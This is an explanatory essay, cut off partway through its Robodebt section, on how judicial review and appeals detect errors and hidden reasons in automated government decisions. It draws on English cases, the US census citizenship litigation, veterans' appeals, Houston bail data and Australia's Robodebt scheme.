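# Whether judicial review can detect errors and hidden reasons in automated government decisions

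## What judicial review looks for and how it finds it

In judicial review, a court checks whether a public authority made a decision lawfully, not whether it made the best decision. In English law, the judge usually asks whether the authority had the power to act as it did, whether it followed a fair procedure, and whether a reasonable authority could have reached the same result. A judge who finds a breach will normally quash the decision, which means treating it as if it had never existed, and send the matter back to the authority. In a merits appeal, by contrast, a tribunal or a second official decides the case afresh, on the facts as well as the law.

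Judges and legislators built these procedures around human officials, but much official work is now done with software. An automated decision is a public decision made by software, or by an official relying on its output. The software ranges from digital checklists to machine-learning systems that have found their own patterns in past cases. In *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture to government lawyers, UK Supreme Court Justice Lord Sales cited a 2024 survey in which 70% of British government bodies were piloting or planning to use artificial intelligence, though it was not yet in wide use.

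Automated government decisions can go wrong in two ways that call for different kinds of search. An error is a fault in the data, the code, the rule or the application of the law that makes a decision wrong or unlawful. A hidden reason is a factor that influenced the decision but does not appear in the authority's stated reason, whether or not anyone meant to conceal it.

### One refused claim, stage by stage

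A hypothetical claimant applies for an income-tested benefit. The department's software searches financial records for her name and date of birth and attributes someone else's savings to her. A second program has given her file a high risk score, partly because of her postcode. The department warns her that it is likely to refuse her claim, and she writes back that the account is not hers. The official who reads her letter sees the score on the screen, disbelieves her, and refuses the claim on the ground that her savings exceed the limit. The savings figure is an error, and the score is a hidden reason because the official would have believed the letter if the score had been low.

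*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) sets out the stages such a claimant could go through in Australia. She first receives notice of the decision, with information on how to seek a review. She learns from it that her savings are over the limit, but perhaps not which account is at issue. She can then ask for a statement of reasons, which should contain the findings on the important facts, the evidence for those findings, and the reasons for the decision. The statement should identify the account, and she can then prove the mix-up. The official will include the risk score only if they regarded it as evidence, and may leave it out in good faith if they saw it as a way of sorting the day's files.

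A merits appeal usually starts inside the department, where a second official looks at the same file and quite possibly the same score. If that fails, an outside tribunal can consider the facts, the law and the policy and make a fresh decision. A letter from the bank settles the matter, and the claimant gets her benefit. But the tribunal didn't need to find out why the first official disbelieved her, because its decision replaces the first one. The appeal corrects the error in her case, but the department keeps using the score on her file and on everyone else's.

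Judicial review is the only proceeding in which the official's disbelief is itself a legal question. The court can rule on whether the decision was lawful and order the department to decide again, but it cannot award the benefit. A claimant who has already won her money therefore has little reason to seek review, and one who has lost needs some ground for suspecting that a score existed.

### Grounds of review that depend on why

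A court can often tell, without examining motive, that an authority lacked a power or skipped a required hearing. Five other grounds for review depend, to different degrees, on knowing why the decision came out as it did. The examples here are English, and most come from *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), the Government Legal Department's guide for civil servants.

An authority acts unlawfully if it relies on a factor that the statute excludes or ignores one that the statute requires it to consider. The Supreme Court explained in a 2020 case about Heathrow Airport that the authority may choose whether to consider factors that the statute neither excludes nor requires. The authority also decides how much weight to give each permitted factor, so long as its choice is rational. In the invented claim, the claimant would challenge the use of the postcode, and might challenge the use of the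 whole score, on this ground of *irrelevant considerations*. Sales suggests that officials may break the rule when they take a program's output out of context and use it for a decision that it was not intended to support.

*Improper purpose* means using a power for a purpose other than the one Parliament gave it for. In 2012 Blackpool council refused to consider a new tenancy for a firm of solicitors that had brought a number of injury claims against the council. The judge found that the council's sole or dominant intention was to punish the firm, and quashed the decision. Where an authority had several purposes, judges look for the dominant one or ask whether the unlawful one significantly influenced the outcome. To apply either test, a judge must know the authority's motives and their relative strength, which are hard to learn from a file.

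*Irrationality* covers decisions that no reasonable authority could have reached. The bar is high, and judges are particularly reluctant to intervene where the decision-maker used professional judgment or technical expertise. An authority may well want to claim that its software applies such judgment or expertise. The fault may be clear from the result alone, or it may lie in the reasoning. In *Naidu* (2016), officials rejected a second visa application automatically because they had rejected the first, although the applicant had sent in considerable new material. The judges could find this flaw by reading the decision, which did not mention the new material.

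*Bias*, in the legal sense, means a stake in the outcome, or some other factor that could keep the decision-maker from judging objectively. A model's tendency to treat one group worse than another is harder to detect than an official's grudge or shareholding. Sales points out that it may stay invisible until the system has made enough decisions for someone to find a pattern in them.

The remaining ground is *failure to exercise discretion*, which English lawyers call fettering. In *Blundell* (2021), the Department for Work and Pensions had power to deduct "any sum", within limits, from a person's benefit to pay off criminal fines. It adopted a policy of always taking the maximum, with no allowance for hardship, and the High Court held this unlawful. The rigidity in that case was visible in the policy, but with software it may lie in the habits of the staff. Sales would regard an official's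 use of a program as potentially lawful if the official had the authority and competence to change the outcome, considered all the relevant data, and exercised more than token oversight. The last condition is hard to prove, because an official who weighed the output and agreed with it may leave the same trace as one who just clicked to accept. Tomlinson, Sheridan and Harkens, in *Judicial Review Evidence in the Era of the Digital State*, note that researchers have repeatedly found people to be biased towards a computer's output.

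### Finding an error and finding a hidden reason

In the 2020 *Johnson* case, judicial review found an error in a rule for calculating Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. The Department for Work and Pensions based each payment on a claimant's earnings in a monthly assessment period. When a payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday, an employer might pay early, so that two salaries landed in one period and none in the next, and benefit payments swung up and down. The Court of Appeal held that the department had applied its regulations correctly, but that its refusal to do anything for this group of claimants was irrational. Claimants could see the rule's effect in their own payments, and nobody had to establish what any official had been thinking.

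*Evans*, decided in 2011, required a different kind of proof. The Lord Chancellor had restricted legal aid for judicial reviews that people bring in the public interest with no direct benefit to themselves. The consultation paper gave a respectable reason, that limited funds should not go to such cases. It did not mention that the Ministry of Defence was worried about the effect of adverse rulings in challenges to military intervention, such as one that Evans, a peace campaigner, had brought earlier. The court held that the Lord Chancellor could make the change for proper reasons but not to avoid adverse rulings. It found that the defence concerns had been material to his decision and quashed the change.

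A reader could have checked every sentence of that consultation paper without finding a mistake, so the judges needed evidence of what one ministry had told another. An affected person can often prove an error by comparing the decision with the facts or the law. To prove a hidden reason, she has to compare the authority's public account with its internal one, which she normally doesn't have.

### Four safeguards and what they assume about an official

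English law has no general duty to give reasons. A statute may impose one, and judges will usually imply one where the decision resembles that of a court, or where fairness requires it. In *Doody*, a case about the minimum terms that prisoners must serve, the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to show "how his mind is working". That wording implies that a person made the decision, had reasons for it, and can report them. Tomlinson and colleagues observe that in a fully automated decision an algorithm in effect replaces the official's mind and reasoning, which used to be important evidence. Even if an official signed the decision, the only true reason they can give may be that "the system returned a fail".

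Besides the stated reasons, courts look at the documents behind a decision. With limited exceptions, American courts work from the administrative record, which is the material the agency had before it when it decided. English courts also start from what the decision-maker had before it, but they seldom order disclosure (the handing over of documents to the other side). They rely instead on the duty of candour, which requires the authority to explain fully the relevant facts and its reasoning, including whatever hurts its case. The justice minister Sarah Sackman confirmed in a parliamentary answer that the duty applies to all parties at every stage (Parallel Parliament, *Judicial Review*, 2025).

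Candour depends on the authority knowing why it decided as it did and telling the court. The *Citizens UK* case of 2018 shows that an authority can fail to tell the court even when no software is involved. A charity had challenged a fast-track process for deciding which unaccompanied asylum-seeking children in France could come to Britain. The High Court never saw some of the evidence that later reached the Court of Appeal, and its absence effectively misled the first judge on three material points. One was that British officials had refused a French request for fuller reasons, at least partly because giving them might invite legal challenge. Lord Justice Singh found a serious breach of the duty of candour, though not necessarily bad faith. Tomlinson and colleagues see the case as a sign that the duty, which authorities police for themselves, is under strain.

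Software weakens the first assumption. A department that bought its system from a contractor can be candid and still be unable to explain an output. The record may also be missing. Under the scheme that let European Union citizens stay in Britain after Brexit, the Home Office sent each applicant's name, date of birth and national insurance number to be checked against tax and benefit databases, and another program turned the results into a pass, a partial pass or a fail. Tomlinson and colleagues found that the Home Office kept no record of the checks, so no one could audit them afterwards.

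Witness evidence is the third safeguard. In judicial review, officials usually give it in written statements, and judges allow live questioning only exceptionally, for instance when the court must itself settle a fact on which the legality of the decision depends. Cross-examination is useful against a person who took part in the reasoning, remembers it, and may contradict the documents under pressure. An official who followed a program's output can truthfully say so and has nothing to add. The useful witness is instead a designer or an outside expert, and Sales thinks courts may have to allow cross-examination of rival experts, which he calls alien to traditional judicial review.

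Judicial review depends on an opponent with a motive to look for faults, which means someone who knows that a decision exists, suspects a fault in it, and can act in time. In England a claimant must apply promptly, and no later than three months after the grounds arose, unless the court extends the period. Someone who has dealt with an official at least has a letter or a conversation that might raise suspicion, but the Metropolitan Police did not tell people that they were on its Gangs Matrix. This database of suspected gang members and of victims of gang violence graded people red, amber or green by the risk they supposedly posed, and it informed decisions on stop and search. According to Tomlinson and colleagues, a person could learn of the tool only by experiencing its effects, and even then would have had to work out what caused them.

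### Why courts distrust reasons that come later

English courts resist an authority's attempts to replace a weak stated reason with a better one. Where the law required reasons at the time of the decision, the authority ordinarily cannot expand or replace them later, particularly if no document from the time supports the new version. Sales explains that even officials acting in good faith may rationalise and shape their account to answer the question the challenge has raised. Whoever drafts the later explanation has usually read the claim and knows which reasons would be lawful. A judge can therefore set a later reason aside without finding that anyone lied.

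The rule has exceptions. Where an authority gave no reasons at first, judges have been willing to consider reasons in its later letters, and they have sometimes accepted supplementary reasons as adequate. They have also refused a remedy where proper reasons arrived before the hearing, because an order to supply them would have achieved nothing. Sales thinks courts should in principle be readier to take this approach with automated systems, since a system often cannot produce reasons immediately without losing the speed for which the authority adopted it. He adds that judges should examine later reasons carefully, especially when the responsible official cannot personally explain why the system reached its result.

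How safe that concession is depends on the software. A program that applies fixed rules will reach the same answer by the same steps when it is run again on the same inputs, so an explanation drawn from the second run can be as good as one given at the time of the decision. An official's reasoning cannot be rerun in this way. But a rerun requires the stored inputs and the exact version of the program, and with a machine-learning model it may yield only the same unexplained answer. Someone must then explain that answer. A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the answer, but an explanation can fit the answer well without doing so. Judges are wary of human explanations given after the event for the same reason.

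### Three kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why a machine-learning system can be hard to understand in a 2016 article. Tomlinson and colleagues apply the distinction to judicial review. Each reason obstructs different safeguards.

Deliberate opacity is secrecy that arises because a supplier wants to protect its product or an authority fears that people who know the rules will game them. It keeps information out of the record, stops the authority from being candid, and leaves the opponent with nothing to attack. This is the kind of opacity that a judge can lift by ordering disclosure, if necessary within a "confidentiality ring" that limits who may read the material.

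Technical opacity arises because few people can read code. An authority may disclose everything it has, and the claimant, her lawyers and the judge may still not understand it. This most weakens the opponent's scrutiny and cross-examination, since an advocate cannot ask probing questions about a program she does not understand. Experts can explain the program, but they are expensive and English courts limit expert evidence. Tomlinson and colleagues are fairly unconcerned about this kind of opacity because they think the basics of automated systems are no harder for lawyers to understand than the environmental models that courts already consider.

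Intrinsic opacity is the most serious kind, because it remains even after full disclosure to competent people. The designers of an older statistical model choose its variables and can point to the weight each one carries. A learning system finds its own patterns, and as Sales notes, its results do not come with explanatory weights attached to particular variables. The authority then can neither give reasons nor be candid about them, because nobody has an explanation to disclose. A designer giving evidence could describe how the team trained the model and still not know why it produced an adverse result for a particular claimant.

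The remaining option is to test the system from outside. Tomlinson and colleagues borrow two extreme cases from Nick Diakopoulos, a scholar of computational journalism. In one, an observer sees all the system's inputs and outputs; in the other, only the outputs. An investigator with both can look for the factor associated with refusals. With outputs alone, she can do little more than compare results across people, if she has enough of them. A single claimant has one output and some of the inputs. Still, Tomlinson and colleagues fairly point out that an algorithm is at least potentially open to inspection, unlike an official's mind.

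The three kinds can occur together. The invented claimant's risk score might come from a model that is a supplier's trade secret, that is written in code she cannot read, and that its own makers cannot explain. A disclosure order would address the secrecy but not the other two problems.

### Why litigated cases cannot yield a detection rate

Reported cases cannot show what share of faulty automated decisions the courts catch, because a fault that nobody found leaves no case. Ten exposed faults could mean that the courts caught about 90% of all faults, if they missed one, or 1%, if they missed 990.

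The existing cases are not a fair sample either. A fault reaches judgment only if someone notices its effect, connects it with a decision, finds help, meets the deadline and persists when the authority may prefer to settle. Faults like the one in *Johnson*, which showed up in people's payments, are therefore more likely to reach judgment than a small distortion spread over many people, none of whom can see the pattern. Lyons and colleagues similarly argue that individual appeals may never reveal a bias in the system as a whole, and that an audit by outsiders may suit that task better. Failed claims are not reliable evidence that a system is sound, because the judge may have missed a fault.

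There is little evidence on how well judicial review detects faults, even in human decisions. Tomlinson and colleagues knew of no empirical study of how evidence works in judicial review, and of no systematic evidence on how authorities discharge the duty of candour across the full range of cases. The breach of that duty in *Citizens UK* was discovered because the missing material emerged on appeal. When such material never emerges, nothing in the judgment shows that it is missing. Individual cases can show that a particular safeguard exposed a particular fault, what access that required and how long it took. To measure how often safeguards expose faults, someone would have to know in advance how many faults there were, for instance by planting them.

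## How well the safeguards work on human decisions

No one knows how often the safeguards detect errors or hidden reasons in human decisions, so the American evidence allows only a partial comparison with software. In one well-documented case, judges concluded that a cabinet member's stated reason was not his real one, after 18 states had sued and the government had handed over more than 12,000 pages of internal documents. Researchers have also studied officials and magistrates who decide thousands of cases a year, hardly any of which get that much scrutiny.

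### The citizenship question in the US census

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship, for the first time since 1950. Census figures determine how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives and affect how much federal money it receives. The Census Bureau, part of Ross's department, expected the question to deter some noncitizen households from replying. The only reason Ross gave in his memo was that the Department of Justice had asked for more precise citizenship data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which, among other things, bans diluting the influence of minority voters.

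Eighteen states and several cities, counties and campaign groups sued. They could read the memo, and in June 2018 the government filed the administrative record, which included the Justice Department's letter and the Bureau's analyses of the question's likely effects. All of this was consistent with what Ross had said.

Ross would probably have won on that material. American courts ask whether an official examined the relevant data and gave a satisfactory explanation connecting the facts with the choice. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), five of the nine US Supreme Court justices held that Ross had done so. The Bureau had wanted to rely on existing government records instead of a question, but it would then have had to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people, rather than 13.8 million with the question. Both methods were imperfect, and the justices held that the choice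 between them was Ross's to make.

The first evidence of a hidden reason came from the government. Soon after filing the record, and at the Justice Department's urging, Ross added a second memo to provide further background. In it, he disclosed that he had begun considering the question in early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The plaintiffs therefore argued that the record was incomplete. The trial judge ordered the government to complete it, and the two sides agreed to add the 12,000 pages.

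Judges could reconstruct what had happened from the emails in those pages. Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing suggested that he had the Voting Rights Act in mind. His director of policy did not know why Ross wanted the question, but thought it was his own job to "find the best rationale". The director first sought a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from the Justice Department's immigration review office, neither of which enforces the Act. When that failed, he had staff look into whether Ross could add the question without a request. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division showed interest only after Ross himself had contacted the Attorney General. Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the letter that followed, and the Justice Department then turned down the Bureau's offer to discuss other ways to meet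 its need.

The trial judge also allowed expert evidence and the questioning of some officials under oath. The Supreme Court blocked the questioning of Ross but not of the acting head of the Civil Rights Division. It is hard to tell how much the testimony added, because the trial judge later held that the documents alone were enough to show that the stated reason was a pretext.

A different majority of five justices upheld that conclusion. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the sole stated reason "seems to have been contrived", and the Court sent the matter back to the department about 15 months after Ross's announcement. According to Courthouse News, judges in Maryland and California had reached similar conclusions. The 2020 census went ahead without the question. Ross's real reason remained unknown. The trial judge found only that it had nothing to do with the Voting Rights Act, and the plaintiffs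 failed to prove that Ross had meant to discriminate.

### The presumption of good faith and its exception

American judges start by assuming that officials have acted properly, which is called the *presumption of regularity*. Justice Thomas, who dissented in the census case, based the presumption on respect for a separate branch of government, whose officers swear an oath and have a constitutional duty to carry out the laws faithfully. A court normally judges a decision on the explanation the agency gave at the time and on the administrative record. It does not reject that explanation merely because the agency may also have had unstated reasons, such as political advantage.

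The exception comes from *Overton Park*, a 1971 case. A judge may look into what officials were thinking, and may allow discovery beyond the record, on a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". A challenger therefore needs some evidence of bad faith before she can use this discovery to look for more. She may find some by asking the court to make the agency complete the record with documents it should have included, which doesn't count as going beyond the record. In the census case, the Supreme Court thought the trial judge should at first have ordered only this. He allowed wider discovery too early, but the completed record largely justified it afterwards.

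The plaintiffs thus owed much of their success to a memo that the government had volunteered, because without it they would have had far less reason to say that anything was missing. Thomas pointed out that the Court had never found the *Overton Park* exception satisfied or struck down a decision as pretextual. He feared that a policy's political opponents could now use accusations of bad faith to force agencies into endless discovery. He also thought that a record would rarely, if ever, contain enough to show that a stated reason had played no part in a decision. He was arguing for judicial restraint, but if he was right, this safeguard will seldom expose a hidden reason. Roberts accepted that judges rarely see such an extensive record when they review this kind of decision, and added that it should stay rare.

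The ruling also does not cover most ordinary hidden reasons. Roberts distinguished the census decision from the typical case, where an agency has both stated and unstated reasons. In England, the court in *Evans* quashed the legal aid change because an improper concern had been material to it, even though a proper reason was available. An American challenger who suspects mixed reasons would have to show that the unstated one was unlawful in itself, for instance because it was discriminatory. The hypothetical claimant in the previous section would face the same difficulty. Her savings figure did influence the official, so nobody could call the stated reason contrived, and the risk score behind it could stay hidden.

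### Veterans' appeals and the limits of checking in bulk

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court gave welfare recipients the right to a hearing before the state cut off their benefits. This and later rulings were based on the idea that court-like procedures would make official decisions more accurate. Federal agencies now decide more cases than all the ordinary federal courts combined. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020) that much of this work has never been accurate enough. They tested one of the favoured remedies, having agencies check their own decisions.

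The researchers studied the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears veterans' appeals over disability compensation and other benefits. A veteran who loses there can appeal to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. According to Stanford Law School's *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System*, the Board began its Quality Review programme in 1998. A computer picked draft decisions at random, and a select team of lawyers read them for legal errors. If they found one, they wrote to the judge responsible, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the office that did this work.

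Because cases were selected for review at random, reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in every other respect. If the review removed errors, veterans should have appealed fewer of the reviewed decisions, and the court should have overturned or sent back fewer of them. Ames and his co-authors examined more than 500,000 cases and found that the reviewed ones fared no better. In a companion paper, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016 and found that review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. They describe their estimates as precise, so they are unlikely to have missed a large benefit.

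The Board reported that its decisions were 94% accurate in 2018, a year in which its output rose from 52,661 cases to 85,288, according to the researchers' article for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*. But the court sent back about 80% of the Board decisions appealed to it over three fiscal years, according to Curda (2023), *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony for Congress's audit body, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, by CCK Law, a firm that writes about veterans' claims, gives about the same figure, with data running to fiscal 2025.

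The Board's accuracy rate and the court's rate of finding fault measure different things, so the court's rate does not show that the Board's true accuracy was nearer 20%. Suppose the Board issues 1,000 decisions, veterans take 50 of them to court, and the court sends back 40. The court has then found fault with 80% of the decisions it saw but only 4% of the total, and a Board claiming 94% accuracy could still be right. The Board and the court also applied different standards. The Board's reviewers looked only for errors that they considered "undebatable", out of respect for the judges' discretion. The court often returned cases because the Board had not adequately explained its findings, and a badly explained refusal may still be the correct result.

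The experiment avoids this difficulty by comparing similar cases. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because the same review was supposed to correct errors and to produce the Board's accuracy figure, so every error a reviewer flagged made the figure worse. If reviewers pass 94 of every 100 drafts, they can correct at most six, however many of the 94 would later fail in court.

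Curda also found that most of the review team and its chief had to agree before anyone could tell a judge about an error, that the judge could then ignore it, and that the Board did not monitor whether judges had made the correction. The Board had lost data, and the auditors could not verify its accuracy rate for two of the four years they examined. They recommended that the Board study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently, but the Board disagreed. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) had already noted that the Department of Veterans Affairs accepted that equally competent officials could reach different decisions on the same evidence, but did not assess how often this happened.

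Veterans could see the decisions and the reasons for them, and the court enforced the duty to give adequate reasons. But although the court sent back four appeals in five, year after year, the Board kept producing decisions with the same fault. Curda reported that the Board had not fully analysed why the court was returning its decisions. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) similarly argue that in American civil courts, where many people have no lawyer, procedural rights mostly help litigants who can use them. They argue that due process must also cover how an institution ensures accuracy across all its cases.

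### Bail rulings in Houston

The study the Board declined to do has a rough counterpart in the criminal courts. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 22,361 bail cases from Harris County, Texas. In each case, a magistrate heard the prosecution and the defence, then either released the defendant on a personal bond, which is a promise to return to court, or required a money bond. Magistrates granted a personal bond in only 17.5% of cases. The data were public because of a settlement in a civil rights lawsuit over the county's bail system.

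Researchers modelled 21 magistrates with *decision trees*, short sequences of yes-or-no questions about matters such as the defendant's age, past offences and outstanding warrants. Several trees can fit the same magistrate about equally well, so the researchers generated every simple tree that fit almost as well as the best one. They called a ruling "unexplainable" if all of these trees predicted it incorrectly. About 18% of rulings were unexplainable, ranging from 2% to 33% across magistrates.

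Manchanda and colleagues checked 100 of the rulings by hand against the written forms, and every one involved a mistake on the form, information from another county, or a detail missing from the database, so the 18% is not a count of arbitrary decisions. For example, two men charged with the same class of family assault looked alike in the data, but the magistrate had noted that one attack was much more violent. The researchers treat all three sources as noise. That seems right for a wrongly ticked box, but bail hearings exist to bring out facts like the violence of an assault. The check also relied on the magistrates' own notes, and the researchers could not test whether a noted detail had affected the ruling.

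The researchers then removed the unexplainable cases and fitted a single tree of at most five levels to each magistrate's remaining rulings. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree reproduced at least 85% of those rulings. This is weaker evidence of rule-like behaviour than it sounds, because the researchers had already removed the cases that simple trees could not handle. A tree that reproduces 85% of the remaining 82% accounts for about 70% of all rulings. Before the removal, the best tree for each magistrate reproduced between about 60% and 99% of rulings.

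The differences between magistrates are more troubling. When the researchers matched cases that looked similar in the data, the same magistrate gave the same ruling 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Unrecorded details must account for some of the disagreement, but they affect both comparisons, so they do not easily explain why agreement dropped when the magistrate changed. The models also drew on different factors for different magistrates. Age mattered for all 21, while race ranked among the more important variables for only some. This does not prove that race influenced any magistrate, since race may stand in for something missing from the data, but it would give an investigator a reason to look. A defendant who saw only one ruling and its written reasons could not have detected this pattern.

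### The dispute over a double standard

If human decisions are this hard to check, critics of automated decisions may be asking more of software than of people. John Zerilli and co-authors made this argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They reviewed evidence that people often lack insight into what drives their own choices, and suggested that calls for fully transparent algorithms overestimate how transparent people are. Someone who asks an official to justify a decision expects to hear about facts, aims and rules, not about the official's brain. Zerilli and his co-authors think that an automated decision needs the same kind of justification, and that regulators who insist on seeing the internal workings may be demanding too much.

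Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2019), in *What's in the Box?*, reach a similar position from administrative law. Their example is a Danish parent who claims compensation for earnings lost while caring for a sick child. If the authority refuses because the illness is not serious enough, it must explain what the law requires, which facts it relied on, and how these led to the refusal. Olsen and colleagues would ask for the same explanation when software helped to produce the decision. They support work on more transparent algorithms, but say that a stricter requirement for software alone would be a new legal standard.

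A proposed "administrative Turing test" would check whether an automated system's explanations are good enough. It is named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. An authority would compare the system's explanations with ones written by people, and could use the system only if a caseworker could not immediately tell them apart.

Such a test would have missed that the central reason given in the census case was contrived. A person wrote Ross's memo, it discussed the evidence and the alternatives, and five justices found the decision reasonably explained, so the memo would have passed easily. A caseworker who reads an explanation can judge whether it is clear, relevant and legally sound, but not whether it gives the real reasons for the decision. Danish law requires an authority's explanation to be truthful as well as sufficient. Taken seriously,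 this existing standard for human decisions already calls for some check on what produced the decision, which for software may mean examining how it works.

American courts inquire more deeply only when a challenger shows bad faith or improper behaviour, and software has no intentions. If a model gives weight to postcodes and nobody at the agency has noticed, the officials have acted honestly and a challenger may never satisfy *Overton Park*. Thomas's reasons for trusting agencies, the oath and the constitutional duty, apply to officials and not to the programs they use. A court that applied the rules for human decisions unchanged could therefore examine software less closely than people.

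### Repetition, testimony and reruns

Those who want stricter rules for software reply that its errors repeat. A fault in a shared program affects everyone whose file meets the same conditions, while a magistrate's mistaken idea about young defendants affects only the cases that magistrate hears. This is a good reason to test a program before an authority relies on it, but it is less clear that each decision then needs a fuller explanation than a human one would. Human faults can also repeat, as the Board's inadequate reasons did, and nobody could correct those by changing code.

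Repetition does not always make a fault easier to find. In Houston, the researchers could compare 21 magistrates and see from their disagreements that the choice of magistrate mattered. If the county had used one program for all its bail decisions, similar defendants would have received similar rulings, including similarly wrong ones, and the researchers would not have had that inconsistency as a warning sign.

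A second reply is that a program cannot testify. This may matter little, since documents supplied most of the proof in the census case and Ross never testified. Lawyers can also question the people around a program, as they did in a dispute over disabled adults' care budgets in Idaho. But the census plaintiffs had emails to use because officials had needed to persuade one another. A program that combines a postcode with an income figure produces no such emails, and it leaves a record only if its designers arranged for one.

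An investigator can rerun software with only the postcode on a file changed and see whether the score changes. No one can do this with a magistrate, so the Houston researchers had to compare pairs of similar cases. Manchanda and colleagues argue that algorithms are easier than judges to test for bias and to fix, because an evaluator can run one on a huge number of cases. However, they are referring to simple public formulas, and they oppose the use of secret or unintelligible models in criminal justice. For other systems, the advantage depends on whether outsiders can get access.

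A rerun also tests only the program. It could show that the invented claimant's postcode raised her risk score, but not whether the official would have believed her letter if the score had been lower. It also could not show why a department chose that program or decided to use it on benefit claims. A challenger who suspects an unstated purpose behind those human decisions needs internal correspondence, like the emails that discredited the stated reason in the census case.

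## Appeals against automated benefit decisions in Australia and South Africa

Under the scheme popularly known as *Robodebt*, the Australian government used a crude calculation from mid-2015 to claim that it had overpaid people on benefits. Hundreds of them won appeals, and in March 2017 a tribunal member set out why the calculation could not prove a debt, but the government kept using it until November 2019. In South Africa, automated checks decide who receives a small monthly grant, and applicants who appeal against a refusal may not submit new evidence. Both systems apply fixed rules that an outsider can state in a sentence or two, so neither raises the problem of a model that its makers cannot explain.

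### How income averaging created false debts

Australia pays unemployment benefits fortnightly. Recipients report their earnings for each fortnight, and earnings above a small allowance reduce that fortnight's payment. The New Daily (2023) explained that the government compared these reports with the tax office's annual figures and issued debt notices through *income averaging*, which assumes that a person earned her annual income in equal amounts each fortnight.

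Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 over the first 13 fortnights of a year, loses her job, and draws benefit for the other 13 fortnights with no earnings. She reports all of this correctly. Averaging assigns A$500 to each of the 26 fortnights, including those in which she earned nothing. Under a simplified benefit rule, she can earn A$100 a fortnight without penalty and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. The program therefore calculates that she was overpaid half of A$400, or A$200, in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit. It records a debt of A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

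Another woman with the same annual figure could really owe A$2,600, if she earned A$500 every fortnight of the year and hid it while she was on benefit. Nobody can tell the two cases apart using the tax record alone, so a mismatch is a good reason to ask an employer for payslips but not evidence of a debt.

Averaging could also err in a person's favour. Someone who drew benefit all year and earned A$13,000 in the first half should lose A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, if her fortnightly benefit was at least A$450. Averaging would deduct only A$200 in each of 26 fortnights, or A$5,200. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who later led a public inquiry into the scheme, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

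Anyone could have found the fault by hand, so the code's opacity did not hide it. Even so, Bill Shorten, the minister responsible for government services when the inquiry reported, put the number of victims at 433,000. The New Daily reported that the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about A$2,000 each.

### The letters and the missing payslips

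The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, first wrote to tell people that their reported income did not match the tax office's figures and to ask them to check the information online. It did not clearly explain that it would average the annual figure if they confirmed it or failed to reply. People who then received a debt notice could see how much the department said they owed, but not necessarily that it had assumed their earnings were steady.

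Even a recipient who guessed the method had to show what she had earned in each fortnight, sometimes several years earlier. Before Robodebt, staff who found a mismatch usually asked the employer for records before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, the department left that work to the recipient and treated the average as correct if she could not do it. Someone whose old employer had closed, or who had thrown away her payslips, might be unable to disprove a debt she did not owe.

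This reversed the burden of proof in practice, although Parliament had not changed the law. The government could recover a debt only if it had grounds for finding that one existed, and a recipient's silence was not such a ground. The hypothetical claimant in the first section could clear up her case with one letter from a bank, but a Robodebt recipient might need a payslip for every fortnight in dispute. Many people paid without contesting the demand. Several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts, according to a report on the inquiry's hearings in The New Daily (2023).

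### The tribunal decisions of 2017

A recipient could ask the department to reconsider and then take a merits appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a transcript published by the Department of Social Services, Shorten recalled that from 2016 the tribunal had questioned the legal basis for averaging. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions with full reasons for holding the method unlawful. He reasoned that the department had to show what the recipient had earned in the relevant fortnights, which an average of her annual earnings did not do. Her failure to produce old payslips did not make up for the department's lack of evidence.

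Carney needed only the person's file, the department's calculation and the statute, not the program's code, to find the error and explain why it was an error. He did this in an ordinary appeal less than two years after the scheme began, whereas the judges in the Dutch childcare benefit cases upheld the authority's demands for years.

The tribunal had two tiers, and it did not routinely publish decisions from the lower one, where Carney sat. The Canberra Times reported the inquiry's finding that an appeal to the upper tier would have made the cases public. Recipients who had won had no reason to appeal. The government did, but an appeal would have let other recipients and their lawyers read the argument against its scheme. The government did not appeal Carney's decisions or similar ones that followed. According to the inquiry, the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions"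 and continued averaging.

This conduct is partly defensible, because a department does not break the law merely by declining to apply one tribunal decision to everybody. Each decision settles one person's case, and another tribunal member may disagree with it. Shorten answered that the government could have appealed if it thought the tribunal was wrong, or changed its policy if it thought the tribunal was right, and it did neither. He was attacking his political opponents, but the inquiry's findings support him on this point. He also cited the inquiry's count of at least 424 cases in which the tribunal had faulted the use of averaging, too many to dismiss as one member's eccentric view.

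The manager of the department's appeals branch, who gave evidence under the name Bundy, told the inquiry that she had not read the key decision. She said her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is fewer than one decision per person per week. The staff had other work, but one person could have read the decisions on averaging and passed on the reasoning. Bundy also said she had not read legal advice from 2014 that averaging would be unlawful.

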